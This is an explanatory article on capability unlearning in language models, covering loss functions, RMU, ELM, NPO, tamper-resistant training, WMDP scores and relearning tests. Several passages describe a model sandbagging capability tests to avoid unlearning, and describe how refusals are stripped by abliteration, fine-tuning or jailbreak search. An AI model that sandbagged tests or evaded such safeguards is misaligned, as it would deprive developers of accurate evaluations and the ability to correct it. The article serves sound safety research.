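# Capability unlearning in language models, and why a model might resist it

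## What capability unlearning is and when it is used

Capability unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it loses one chosen ability or body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers usually target abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. They borrowed the idea from work on privacy and copyright, where it meant undoing the effect of particular data. By early 2024, some were proposing it as a safety measure for models that turn out to be too good at something dangerous. It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked, because a model that has stopped giving the right answers may still contain them.

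### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with a stretch of text to predict what text comes next. The weights start out random. During training, a program gives the model a piece of text, measures how wrong its prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The model's abilities in areas such as chemistry or Python develop as a by-product of better prediction, without anyone writing facts into it by hand. These abilities are spread across the weights, so an engineer can't remove the ability to carry out cyberattacks by deleting a single entry.

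Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training after the main run, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to make the assistant refuse certain requests. Most unlearning methods also use fine-tuning, with two collections of text. The *forget set* contains texts whose content the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains texts on which it should perform as well as before. The retain set is important because a model can also be made to fail a test on cyberattacks by damaging all of its abilities.

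### Deleting data and deleting an ability

European privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and authors have sued AI companies over books in the training data. Complaints like these concern particular texts, and the developer's job is to undo what those texts did to the model. (Even that is less simple than it sounds. As Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song usually has no idea which documents, quotations and near-copies in a huge training corpus taught the model to reproduce it.)

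In capability unlearning, the developer wants to remove an ability but has no list of texts to delete, so it has to decide where the ability begins and ends. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use the example of help with bomb-making. The training data can't settle whether the model should lose only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them, so somebody has to choose. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the phrase "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified set of training texts, and would call most of the safety work something else, such as suppression. Using one term for both hides the fact that reporting a low score on dangerous questions and reporting a faithful deletion are different claims that need different evidence.

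Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, also distinguish removing private data from removing abilities. They consider the former more workable because the target is an identifiable piece of data. Abilities are harder to remove. For example, a model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis may reconstruct it from the ordinary chemistry it retains. Some researchers also try to unlearn bad behaviour, such as toxic language, but *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats that as a separate problem from unlearning dangerous knowledge, on the ground that models represent the two differently.

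### From a high score to a release

Suppose a developer tests a new model on four-option multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, like those in WMDP, a public question set on hazardous knowledge. The model gets 80% right, where guessing would give 25%. If we assume, crudely, that the model either has the answer or picks at random, then the share *k* of questions for which it has the answer satisfies *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.80, so *k* is about 73%.

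The developer now compares the score with a *capability threshold*, the level of measured ability at which it has said it will take extra safety measures. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the companies' frameworks as having two assessments. In the first, the capability assessment, the developer checks whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer applies safeguards and then, in the second, assesses how well they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

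Suppose the threshold in our example is 60%. Real thresholds are vaguer and concern what a model would enable people to do, such as whether it would substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A quiz score is only indirect evidence of that. In March 2024, Time reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 82% of the biology questions in such a set, but research at that point suggested it was no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet.

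Still, 80 is more than 60, so the developer tries to unlearn the capability. It might build a forget set from attack code and write-ups of break-ins, and a retain set from general text and plenty of ordinary programming, the skill that unlearning is most likely to damage by accident. Then it tests the model again. The score on the cyberattack test should have dropped (to 27%, say), and scores on other tests should have hardly changed. If both hold, the developer decides whether to release the model, and to whom. Releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain, is a much bigger step than letting customers send questions to a model on the developer's own servers.

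Unlearning is appealing at this point because it works on a model that already exists. *Data filtering* leaves dangerous texts out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. Developers have to do this before they have seen a score, and filtering afterwards means repeating the whole training run. *Gradient routing* also has to be done during training. It lets chosen data change only chosen parts of the network, so that the developer can later delete those parts. *Distillation* can come later, but it requires training a new model to imitate the outputs of the existing one.

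Capability unlearning is so far more a proposal than a routine practice. The Frontier Model Forum lists targeted unlearning among "exploratory methods" and says that developers rely more heavily on safeguards they apply after deployment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards when their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developer uses the first test to decide whether to alter the model, so a model that could foresee the alteration, and had goals it would set back, would have a reason to do badly on the test.

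### Why a refusal may not be enough

Developers already train models to refuse, which takes fewer resources than unlearning but leaves the ability in place. Refusal training is the plainest example of *suppression*, which stops the model from using information but leaves it in the weights, as opposed to *removal*, which takes the information out.

On an open-weight model, anyone with the weights can undo that suppression. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fine-tuning on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can remove a model's refusals. Another technique, abliteration, needs no examples of harmful answers. It finds the internal patterns that the model uses to recognise requests it should refuse, and cancels them. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a test in which Financial Times journalists used a free tool to remove the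 refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes on ordinary hardware. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

*Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism compared a smaller Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after abliteration. The original model scored 97 out of 100 on a benchmark of how consistently models refuse terrorist requests, and the abliterated version scored about 3. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for. It does not measure whether anyone could carry out the plan. Abliteration is hard to apply to a closed model because outsiders cannot access its weights, but users can still look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals.

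If the knowledge is gone from the weights, an attacker gains nothing by removing the model's refusals. Someone with the weights of an open-weight model can always teach it the subject again, for example by training it on virology papers, but finding and supplying that material is more work than unlocking knowledge the model already has. This advantage depends on the knowledge actually being removed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a modest amount of fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore an "unlearned" capability, in which case unlearning provides little more protection than a refusal would.

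The other reason to remove dangerous knowledge is that a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with what its developers intend, could use it itself. Training the model to refuse requests offers little protection against this, because no one has to make a request.

Fabien Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, argues for removal on both grounds but goes into most detail about the misaligned model. He sorts the knowledge worth removing by how hard it would be to rediscover. Virology is very hard to rediscover from scratch, and so are most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory and what its geopolitical position is. But a capable model could probably rediscover known types of software flaw, persuasion strategies and ideas about how an AI system might gain power, given enough thinking time. Roger still expects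 removing this second kind of knowledge to help, provided the developer does at least basic monitoring of the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Presumably the model would have to rediscover the knowledge in that reasoning, where a monitor could catch it.

One way he suggests to remove knowledge is to train the model on false facts mixed with true ones until it cannot tell them apart. He writes that it is hard for a model to hack out of a data centre if 90% of the vulnerabilities it has learned are fake and trying a fake one is likely to get it caught. He would make exceptions for models that need the knowledge for their work, so a developer might keep one variant for cybersecurity and another, with less of this knowledge, for everything else.

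Roger acknowledges that removal cannot separate good uses of the same knowledge from bad ones, since a student in a hacking competition and a criminal need much the same skills. It also can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt, or from rediscovering what it lost, and stronger models will rediscover more. He therefore claims a benefit only for a limited period, when models are already dangerous and useful but not yet far more capable than humans, and he claims none against a radically superintelligent system. His argument is about what removal would be worth if it worked, and whether anyone can achieve it is a separate question.

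### The ideal standard

What would complete success look like? The standard answer is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Yoon and colleagues give the formal version. Call the training data *D* and the forget set *F*, so that *D* \ *F* is everything else. Imagine training a fresh model from scratch on *D* \ *F*. Training involves chance (the random starting weights, for one), so this gives a spread of possible models and not a single one. Unlearning is *exact* if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as the retrained ones. It is *approximate* if the distance between the two distributions is at most some small tolerance τ:

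Dist(unlearned, retrained) ≤ τ

Researchers can measure that distance on the weights themselves or on the models' behaviour. A common variant borrows from the mathematics of privacy. It requires that, for every set *S* of possible outcomes,

Pr[unlearned in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained in *S*] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both close to zero, no test can reliably tell an unlearned model from one that never saw the texts.

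By this standard, the ideal score in the running example is probably above 25%. A model that had never read about cyberattacks but had learned ordinary programming and networking could rule out some of the wrong options, and might score 40%. If so, the target is 40%, and a method that pushes the score down to 25% has not made the model resemble one that never learned about cyberattacks. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about scores that measure how much of a reference answer a model reproduces. A blanket refusal would score close to zero, while the retrained model might well give a partly correct answer.

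The standard can also be too weak for safety. Suppose the retrained model scored 65%, because general computing knowledge is enough to work out most of the answers. Then even perfect unlearning of the forget set would leave the model above the developer's 60% threshold. Matching the retrained model shows that the influence of certain texts is gone, which is what a privacy regulator cares about. But a developer worried about cyberattacks needs to limit what the model can still do, so it would have to enlarge the forget set or rely on other safeguards. It can also seldom check the match for a large model, because checking requires the expensive retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid.

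### Three explanations of a low score

The model's drop from 80% to 27% on the retest could have three explanations. The capability may be gone, with the information no longer in the weights. It may be suppressed, meaning the information is still there but the unlearning procedure has blocked the model from using it to answer. Or the model may be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model could also sandbag on the original test, which would do more damage because a model that deliberately scored 50% would fall below the 60% threshold, and the developer would never begin unlearning.

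The score looks the same in all three cases. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told Time in 2024 that testing whether a model readily answers questions is easy, but that such a test may not show whether the information has left the model. Later research supports her doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a study of publicly available unlearned models in which most still ranked the correct answer highest by another measure. Pushing the score lower doesn't settle the matter either. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

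Developers can look beyond the score with a *relearning test*, which trains the unlearned model further on a little data and measures how fast the lost capability returns. In a careful version that Roger describes, they take a set of unrelated facts that the model should have lost, fine-tune it on some of them, and test it on the rest. The training pushes the model to answer as well as it can, but because the facts are unrelated, it doesn't teach the model the held-out ones. If accuracy on the held-out facts rises, the information was already in the weights. Roger expects this test to be fairly robust to sandbagging, since the fine-tuning rewards right answers to the same kind of question that the test asks. A rise in accuracy would be evidence that the capability remained, but it would not show whether the unlearning procedure had blocked the answers or the model had been withholding them.

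## How unlearning methods work and how they score on standard tests

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. The loss has two parts. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the retain set:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

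Fine-tuning lowers this total by repeatedly moving the weights slightly against the *gradient*, the direction that raises the total fastest. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

### The weight on the retain loss

The developer chooses α, which works as an exchange rate between forgetting and general ability. A change that lowers the forget loss by 1 is worth making only if it raises the retain loss by less than 1/α. A large α protects the model's other abilities but may leave dangerous knowledge in place, while a small α gives more forgetting and more damage. (Some papers put the weight on the forget loss instead, so that a larger number means more forgetting.)

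Setting α to zero removes the retain loss, and the model can then lose knowledge it was meant to keep. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) tested their own method without the retain loss on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. The model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4% to 24.3%, about what guessing would give. But its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, also fell to the level of guessing, from 58.5% to 23.6%.

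A moderate retain loss can improve forgetting, if forgetting means resembling a model that never saw the texts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Negative Preference Optimization* using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them before fine-tuning, so researchers can make the ideal comparison model with little compute by fine-tuning another copy without the authors to be forgotten. TOFU's "forget quality" score measures how hard it is to tell the unlearned model from that comparison model.

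Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model forget 10% of the authors, and raised the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5. General ability rose throughout, but forget quality peaked at a weight of about 2 and then fell. They suspect that the retain loss at first helped the model keep the form of a normal answer while getting the facts wrong, much as the comparison model did. Beyond 2, the retain loss probably began to interfere with forgetting.

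### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The simplest forget loss runs ordinary training backwards. Write *p*(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the model assigns to a text *y* after a prompt *x*. Ordinary training minimises the average of −log *p*(*y*|*x*), which makes the training texts more probable. *Gradient ascent* flips the sign:

forget loss = average of log *p*(*y*|*x*) over the forget set

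As the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01 to one in a million, its logarithm falls from −0.7 to −4.6 to −13.8, with no lower limit. Each step also keeps moving the weights about as far as the last, because an example the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient of about constant size. Zhang and colleagues show this for a simple classifier. Other abilities depend on the same weights, so they soon fail too.

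Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors in TOFU, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then dropped drastically. They found that the right moment to stop early varied from case to case with no clear pattern. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, cites a case in which gradient ascent raised a model's perplexity to about 10⁷¹. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that assigned equal probability to 50,000 possible next words would have a perplexity of only 50,000.

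Gradient ascent raises the loss on a text, but this doesn't undo what the text did to the weights, because later training built on those changes and mixed them with other changes. Shankar and colleagues describe gradient ascent as starting a new path through the space of possible weights rather than retracing the old one.

*Gradient difference* adds the retain loss, here with weight λ:

loss = average of log *p*(*y*|*x*) over the forget set − λ × average of log *p*(*y*|*x*) over the retain set

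This slows the damage, but if one gradient is much longer than the other, it almost entirely determines the step's direction. NGDiff, a 2025 variant, divides each gradient by its length before subtracting. Shankar and colleagues report that on TOFU it kept 40% more general ability than standard gradient difference, with comparable forgetting.

### Negative preference optimisation

*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, changes the forget loss so that the push fades as the model forgets. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a method that trains assistants on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO has only rejected answers, which are the texts in the forget set. With *p*₀ for the original model's probability and β for a positive number that the developer chooses, the loss is

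forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (*p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*|*x*))^β)

The ratio *p*/*p*₀ starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the model forgets, so the loss approaches log 1 = 0 and can't go below it. Without the added 1 inside the logarithm, the formula would be gradient ascent again, up to constants.

The gradient makes the difference easier to see. For each example, NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

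*w* = 2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p*₀^β)

At the start *p* equals *p*₀, so *w* is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. When the probability of a forget text has dropped to a hundredth of its original value, *w* is about 0.02 with β = 1, and that text has almost no further effect on the model's weights. With β = 0.1, *w* is still 0.77. The method therefore behaves like gradient ascent for much longer when β is small, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the two become identical as β approaches zero.

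They also prove that, in a simple logistic model, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) likewise credits the lower bound on the loss with making the process more stable.

The change made a large practical difference on TOFU. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B forget 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method they compared that achieved meaningful forget quality while keeping most of the model's general ability. They did not test it on dangerous knowledge. A model learns the TOFU authors in a short round of fine-tuning, but it learns virology from many texts during its main training run, so success on TOFU is only weak evidence that the method would work on virology.

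NPO also shares a weakness with gradient ascent. Probabilities add up to 1, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely. Shankar and colleagues describe a "squeezing effect" in which some of that probability goes to paraphrases of the answer the developer wanted to remove, and a test for the original wording would miss them.

### Representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced *representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, which works on a model's internal signals instead of its answers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. RMU scrambles the activations on forget texts at one layer and tries to keep them unchanged on retain texts.

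Let *h*(*t*) be the activations for token *t* in the model under training, and *h*₀(*t*) the activations in a frozen copy of the original. Let *u* be a random vector of length 1, drawn once and then fixed, and *c* a number that sets how long the target vector should be. Then

forget loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* × *u*‖² over tokens in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over tokens in the retain set

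The forget loss moves the activations on every dangerous text towards the same meaningless point. Li and colleagues first tried a version that steered the activations towards those of a novice, but found that the direction hardly mattered. The effect came from making the activations much longer, which seems to leave later layers unable to process them.

They adjusted only three layers, with at most 500 updates. They set α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. These values are large because the two losses are on different scales, since the distance to the random target starts out large and the distance to the original activations starts at zero.

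### One RMU update by hand

Suppose activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and each text is a single token. Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 10, so the target is (6, 8). The forget text has activations (2, 1), which are 4 and 7 short of the target, so the forget loss is 4² + 7² = 65.

To reduce the squared distance, the update moves the activations by twice the gap, here (8, 14), times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the activations move by (0.8, 1.4) to (2.8, 2.4), and the forget loss falls to 3.2² + 5.6² = 41.6. The retain loss doesn't affect this first update because the model still matches its frozen copy.

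But the program can only change weights, and the model uses the same weights for every text. The simplest kind of layer multiplies an incoming vector of length 1 by a table of weights. In such a layer, the update also moves the activations of any other text, in proportion to how similar its incoming vector is to the forget text's (1 if they are the same, 0 if they have nothing in common). If a retain text has similarity 0.5 and activations (1, 3), its activations move half as far as the forget text's, by (0.4, 0.7), to (1.4, 3.7). Its retain loss is now 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65.

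On the second update, the retain loss pulls back. With α = 4, the two pulls on the retain text cancel out, so it stays where it is while the forget text moves on to (3.28, 3.24). The retain text then starts to drift back towards (1, 3).

Suppose a page from a virology textbook has similarity 0.9 to the forget text but isn't in the retain set. The first update moves its activations by (0.72, 1.26), almost as far as those of the forget text, and the loss doesn't measure this shift. Real networks are more complicated, but RMU's virology scores suggest that something similar happens in them.

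### Erasure of language memory

The idea of steering towards a novice came back in another form in *erasure of language memory*, or ELM, the method of Gandikota and colleagues. It applies the idea to the model's predictions. The developer first gets three predictions from the original model for each next token in a forget text: one with no special introduction, one after an introduction that attributes the text to an expert in bioweapons, and one after an introduction that attributes it to a novice. The target prediction is

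target ∝ plain × (novice / expert)^η

where η sets the strength and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The forget loss measures how far the new model's predictions are from this target. The retain loss trains the new model to match the original's predictions on other texts.

Suppose only two tokens could come next, a technical term and a vague word. The plain prediction gives the technical term 60%, the expert prediction 80% and the novice prediction 20%. With η = 1, the technical term gets 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the vague word gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. After rescaling, the technical term falls from 60% to about 9%.

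Unlike gradient ascent, this gives training a definite stopping point. It also aims for something closer to ordinary ignorance than the scrambled signals RMU produces. Smaller models wrote gibberish when asked about the erased subject, so Gandikota and colleagues added a third loss to keep the text fluent. Larger models didn't need it. The team trained only small add-on matrices in the early layers, which limits how much of the network the method can disturb.

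However, the target is only as good as the model's imitation of a novice, so ELM will suppress the wrong things where that imitation is poor.

### Tamper-resistant training

None of these forget losses accounts for changes someone might make to the weights after release, but *tamper-resistant training* (TAR) tries to. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented it as a way to restrict weapons knowledge in open-weight models and to make their refusals harder to remove. The paper reports that TAR withstood the paper's own red-teaming, in which researchers play the attacker.

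TAR relies on meta-learning, which in general means training a model with an eye to how it will respond to later training. That is expensive, because each update has to take account of further updates that might follow it. Shankar and colleagues describe a cheaper approach, NPO+SAM, which looks for weights θ that minimise

(largest forget loss at θ + δ, for any change δ no longer than ρ) + λ × retain loss at θ

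Here δ is a small change an attacker might make to the weights. The method estimates the most harmful δ with a single gradient calculation, temporarily applies it to the weights, and computes the forgetting update from that point. This should produce a model that still fails on the forget set after small changes to its weights. According to Shankar and colleagues, NPO+SAM matched TAR's robustness on equivalent tasks and ran more than 600 times faster. However, the formula only covers changes up to size ρ, and an attacker could make larger ones.

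### The range of methods in 2026

By mid-2026, researchers had produced many more variants. Shankar and colleagues compare thirteen gradient-based methods, several of which are fixes for gradient ascent. One, GD+Sine, passes part of the update through a sine function so it can't grow without limit. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. Forgetting-MarI, from 2025, tries to remove only what the forget set adds to the retain set, so the model keeps anything it could have learned from harmless texts.

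Other approaches avoid this kind of fine-tuning. *Model editing* finds where the network stores a particular fact and rewrites the weights there, but one well-known version, ROME, gets substantially worse as the number of edits grows, which is a problem for removing a whole subject. Methods based on *differential privacy* add noise during training to limit the influence of any single example, with a mathematical guarantee. However, developers have to use them from the start, and the noise makes the model less capable. Other methods change the model's prompts or outputs and leave the weights alone, which only makes sense when the attacker can't access the weights.

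Shankar and colleagues judge that twelve of the thirteen gradient-based methods achieve only suppression. They rate Forgetting-MarI slightly higher because, in their view, it comes close to weakening the information inside the network. They conclude that no existing method reliably makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They based these ratings on the literature rather than on a single experiment comparing all thirteen methods, so small differences between the ratings deserve little confidence.

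### The WMDP benchmark

RMU and ELM are known largely for their results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that Li and colleagues published together with RMU. Before that, companies kept most of their tests for dangerous knowledge private, and outside researchers had no common way to tell whether an unlearning method worked. WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop.

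Academics and technical consultants worked out the steps an attacker would have to take, such as choosing and building a pathogen, or finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. Then they wrote questions about knowledge the attacker would need. About 60% of the cyber questions concern finding flaws and building attack tools, which Li and colleagues say is often the hardest part of an attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

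An exam on how to build weapons could help someone build them, so the writers asked about knowledge one step removed from the danger, such as the general techniques that come before a hazardous experiment or the individual components of a cyberweapon. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts screened each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

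For biology, this left 122 questions that were too sensitive to publish, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. This is decent evidence that unlearning the public material also affects more dangerous facts. However, the private questions were written through the same process as the public ones, so they don't show how far the effect extends beyond questions written that way.

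The forget set for biology consisted of research papers, including those used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "binary exploitation" and had a language model pick out the passages with detailed attack instructions. RMU training never used the questions themselves.

### Scores before and after unlearning

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 25.

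| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

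RMU lowered scores on WMDP, which measures dangerous knowledge, most of the way to chance, while the overall MMLU score fell by only one or two points. Li and colleagues also tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, lowered the biology score only to 59.5% but cut MMLU to 44.7%, and it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. The comparison may slightly overstate RMU's advantage, because at least one of the older methods, SCRUB, works poorly without most of the original texts that taught the model the subject.

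Gandikota and colleagues roughly reproduced RMU's scores on Zephyr-7B, but RMU did less well on Llama-3-8B, where it left the biology score at 49.4% and cut MMLU from 62.1% to 40.1%. Their own method, ELM, brought biology down to 33.3% on the same model and kept MMLU at 57.2%. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so this doesn't prove that ELM is better. It does suggest that RMU needs the right settings for each model and can fail badly without them.

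ELM also worked on larger models. On Llama-3-70B, it reduced the biology score from 82.4% to 32.1% and the cyber score from 54.8% to 28.0%. Today's frontier models are far more capable than models of this generation, and we shouldn't assume that the same methods would do so little damage to them.

### What a score near chance can show

These scores are near chance but not at it. A model that guessed on all 1,273 biology questions would usually score within about 2.4 points of 25%. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU, well outside that range. After the same correction for lucky guesses as before, it could still answer about 8% of the questions, or roughly 100 of them.

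A low score does show that the model no longer answers correctly when asked in the ordinary way. That is useful against people who can only send questions to a model on the developer's servers. Li and colleagues also simulated a more determined attacker with a program that searches for a string of characters that will jailbreak the model. Before unlearning, the program got Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps. After RMU, the model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. But they tried only one prompt on biology and one on cybersecurity.

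A model that had never studied virology would presumably write fluent sentences about it but get the facts wrong. The gibberish therefore suggests that RMU may only have suppressed the facts, by disrupting how the model handles texts on the subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, and they found that further training on the cyber forget set brought the cyber score back.

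WMDP also tests only whether the model can pick out a fact from four options. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The first claim is less certain, because a capable model that lacks the knowledge could still use documents in the prompt. The questions also stay fixed as threats change, and Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety.

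A model can lose harmless knowledge while its MMLU average stays steady. Virology and computer security are only two of dozens of subjects, so even a complete loss of both would barely move the average. After unlearning, Yi-34B's computer security score fell by 38 points, and its virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, and Li and colleagues wanted the model to keep that knowledge.

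To preserve harmless knowledge in fields such as virology, Li and colleagues collected retain texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with general text from Wikipedia. When the retain set was too close to the forget set, the model tended to relearn what RMU was trying to remove. RMU also damaged related knowledge when they used it to unlearn law as an exercise. Zephyr-7B's scores in international and professional law fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, as intended, but its score in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

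How much this matters depends on the subject. Li and colleagues think biology is the best candidate for unlearning, because some of its dangerous knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, has little use in defence. Cybersecurity defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers, so Li and colleagues suggest giving approved professionals access to the original model. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

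## Whether further training brings the capability back

Li and colleagues restored an RMU model's cyber score by training it further on the cyber forget set. The extra training may have uncovered knowledge that RMU had left in place, or it may have taught the knowledge again, and the restored score alone isn't enough to tell which. The speed of recovery is a clue, but nobody knows how fast a model that had lost the knowledge would relearn it, so there is no natural cut-off between the two cases.

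### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem with a relearning test that Roger also describes in his case for unlearning. They unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, fine-tune the unlearned model on T, and test it on V.

Training on T can't teach the model the facts in V, but it can undo whatever was stopping the model from answering questions about them, because the unlearning method treated both sets alike. If accuracy on V jumps, the answers were still in the weights after unlearning.

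Behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Call the answer *Y*, the trained weights θ, and the weights after unlearning *U*(θ). The method has fully removed the fact if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had started in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would look no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V after retraining as a stand-in. High accuracy means the information must be there. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because some other way of extracting the facts might have worked.

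### A worked example

Suppose the developer from the earlier example writes 1,000 four-option questions about cyberattack facts that are unrelated to one another. The developer applies unlearning to the model for all of these facts, then splits the questions into a set T of 800 and a set V of 200. Unlearning cuts the model's score on V from 80% to 27%. The developer then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and its score on V rises to 72%.

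Some of that rise could come from learning patterns in the questions, for instance that the longest option is often right. To check, the developer gives the same training to a model that never saw any of the facts, and that model reaches 31% on V. So test-taking skill might account for about 6 points above guessing. The rest of the 45-point rise must have come from knowledge already in the weights.

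The developer also gives the original model the same training, and it scores 82%. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

Here the recovery rate is 72/82, or 88%. The rate doesn't start from zero, because a model with none of the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 25/82, or about 30%. If we correct both scores for lucky guesses, the unlearned model has the answer to 63% of the questions and the original to 76%, so about 82% of the knowledge came back. The correction hardly matters when recovery is high, but a recovery rate of around 30% means the unlearning was almost completely successful.

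### High recovery rates in 2024

Deeb and Roger ran this test in 2024, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions, four for T and one for V. They tested gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning, and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

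Recovery rates were above 88% for all three methods, in settings where the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep. With two runs of 157 questions each, the sampling error on an accuracy is at most about 5.5 points, far too small to explain these recovery rates.

Even when the retain loss does not hold them back, these methods can wreck a model without removing the facts from it. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, no better than guessing, retraining still brought back most of the event dates. Gradient ascent with no retain loss often gave the same result.

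The results were different for facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented names and birth dates, then tried to make it unlearn them. RMU again hid the facts without removing them, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are relatively easy to reverse. The finding comes from only one data set, but it is another reason to distrust good results on TOFU.

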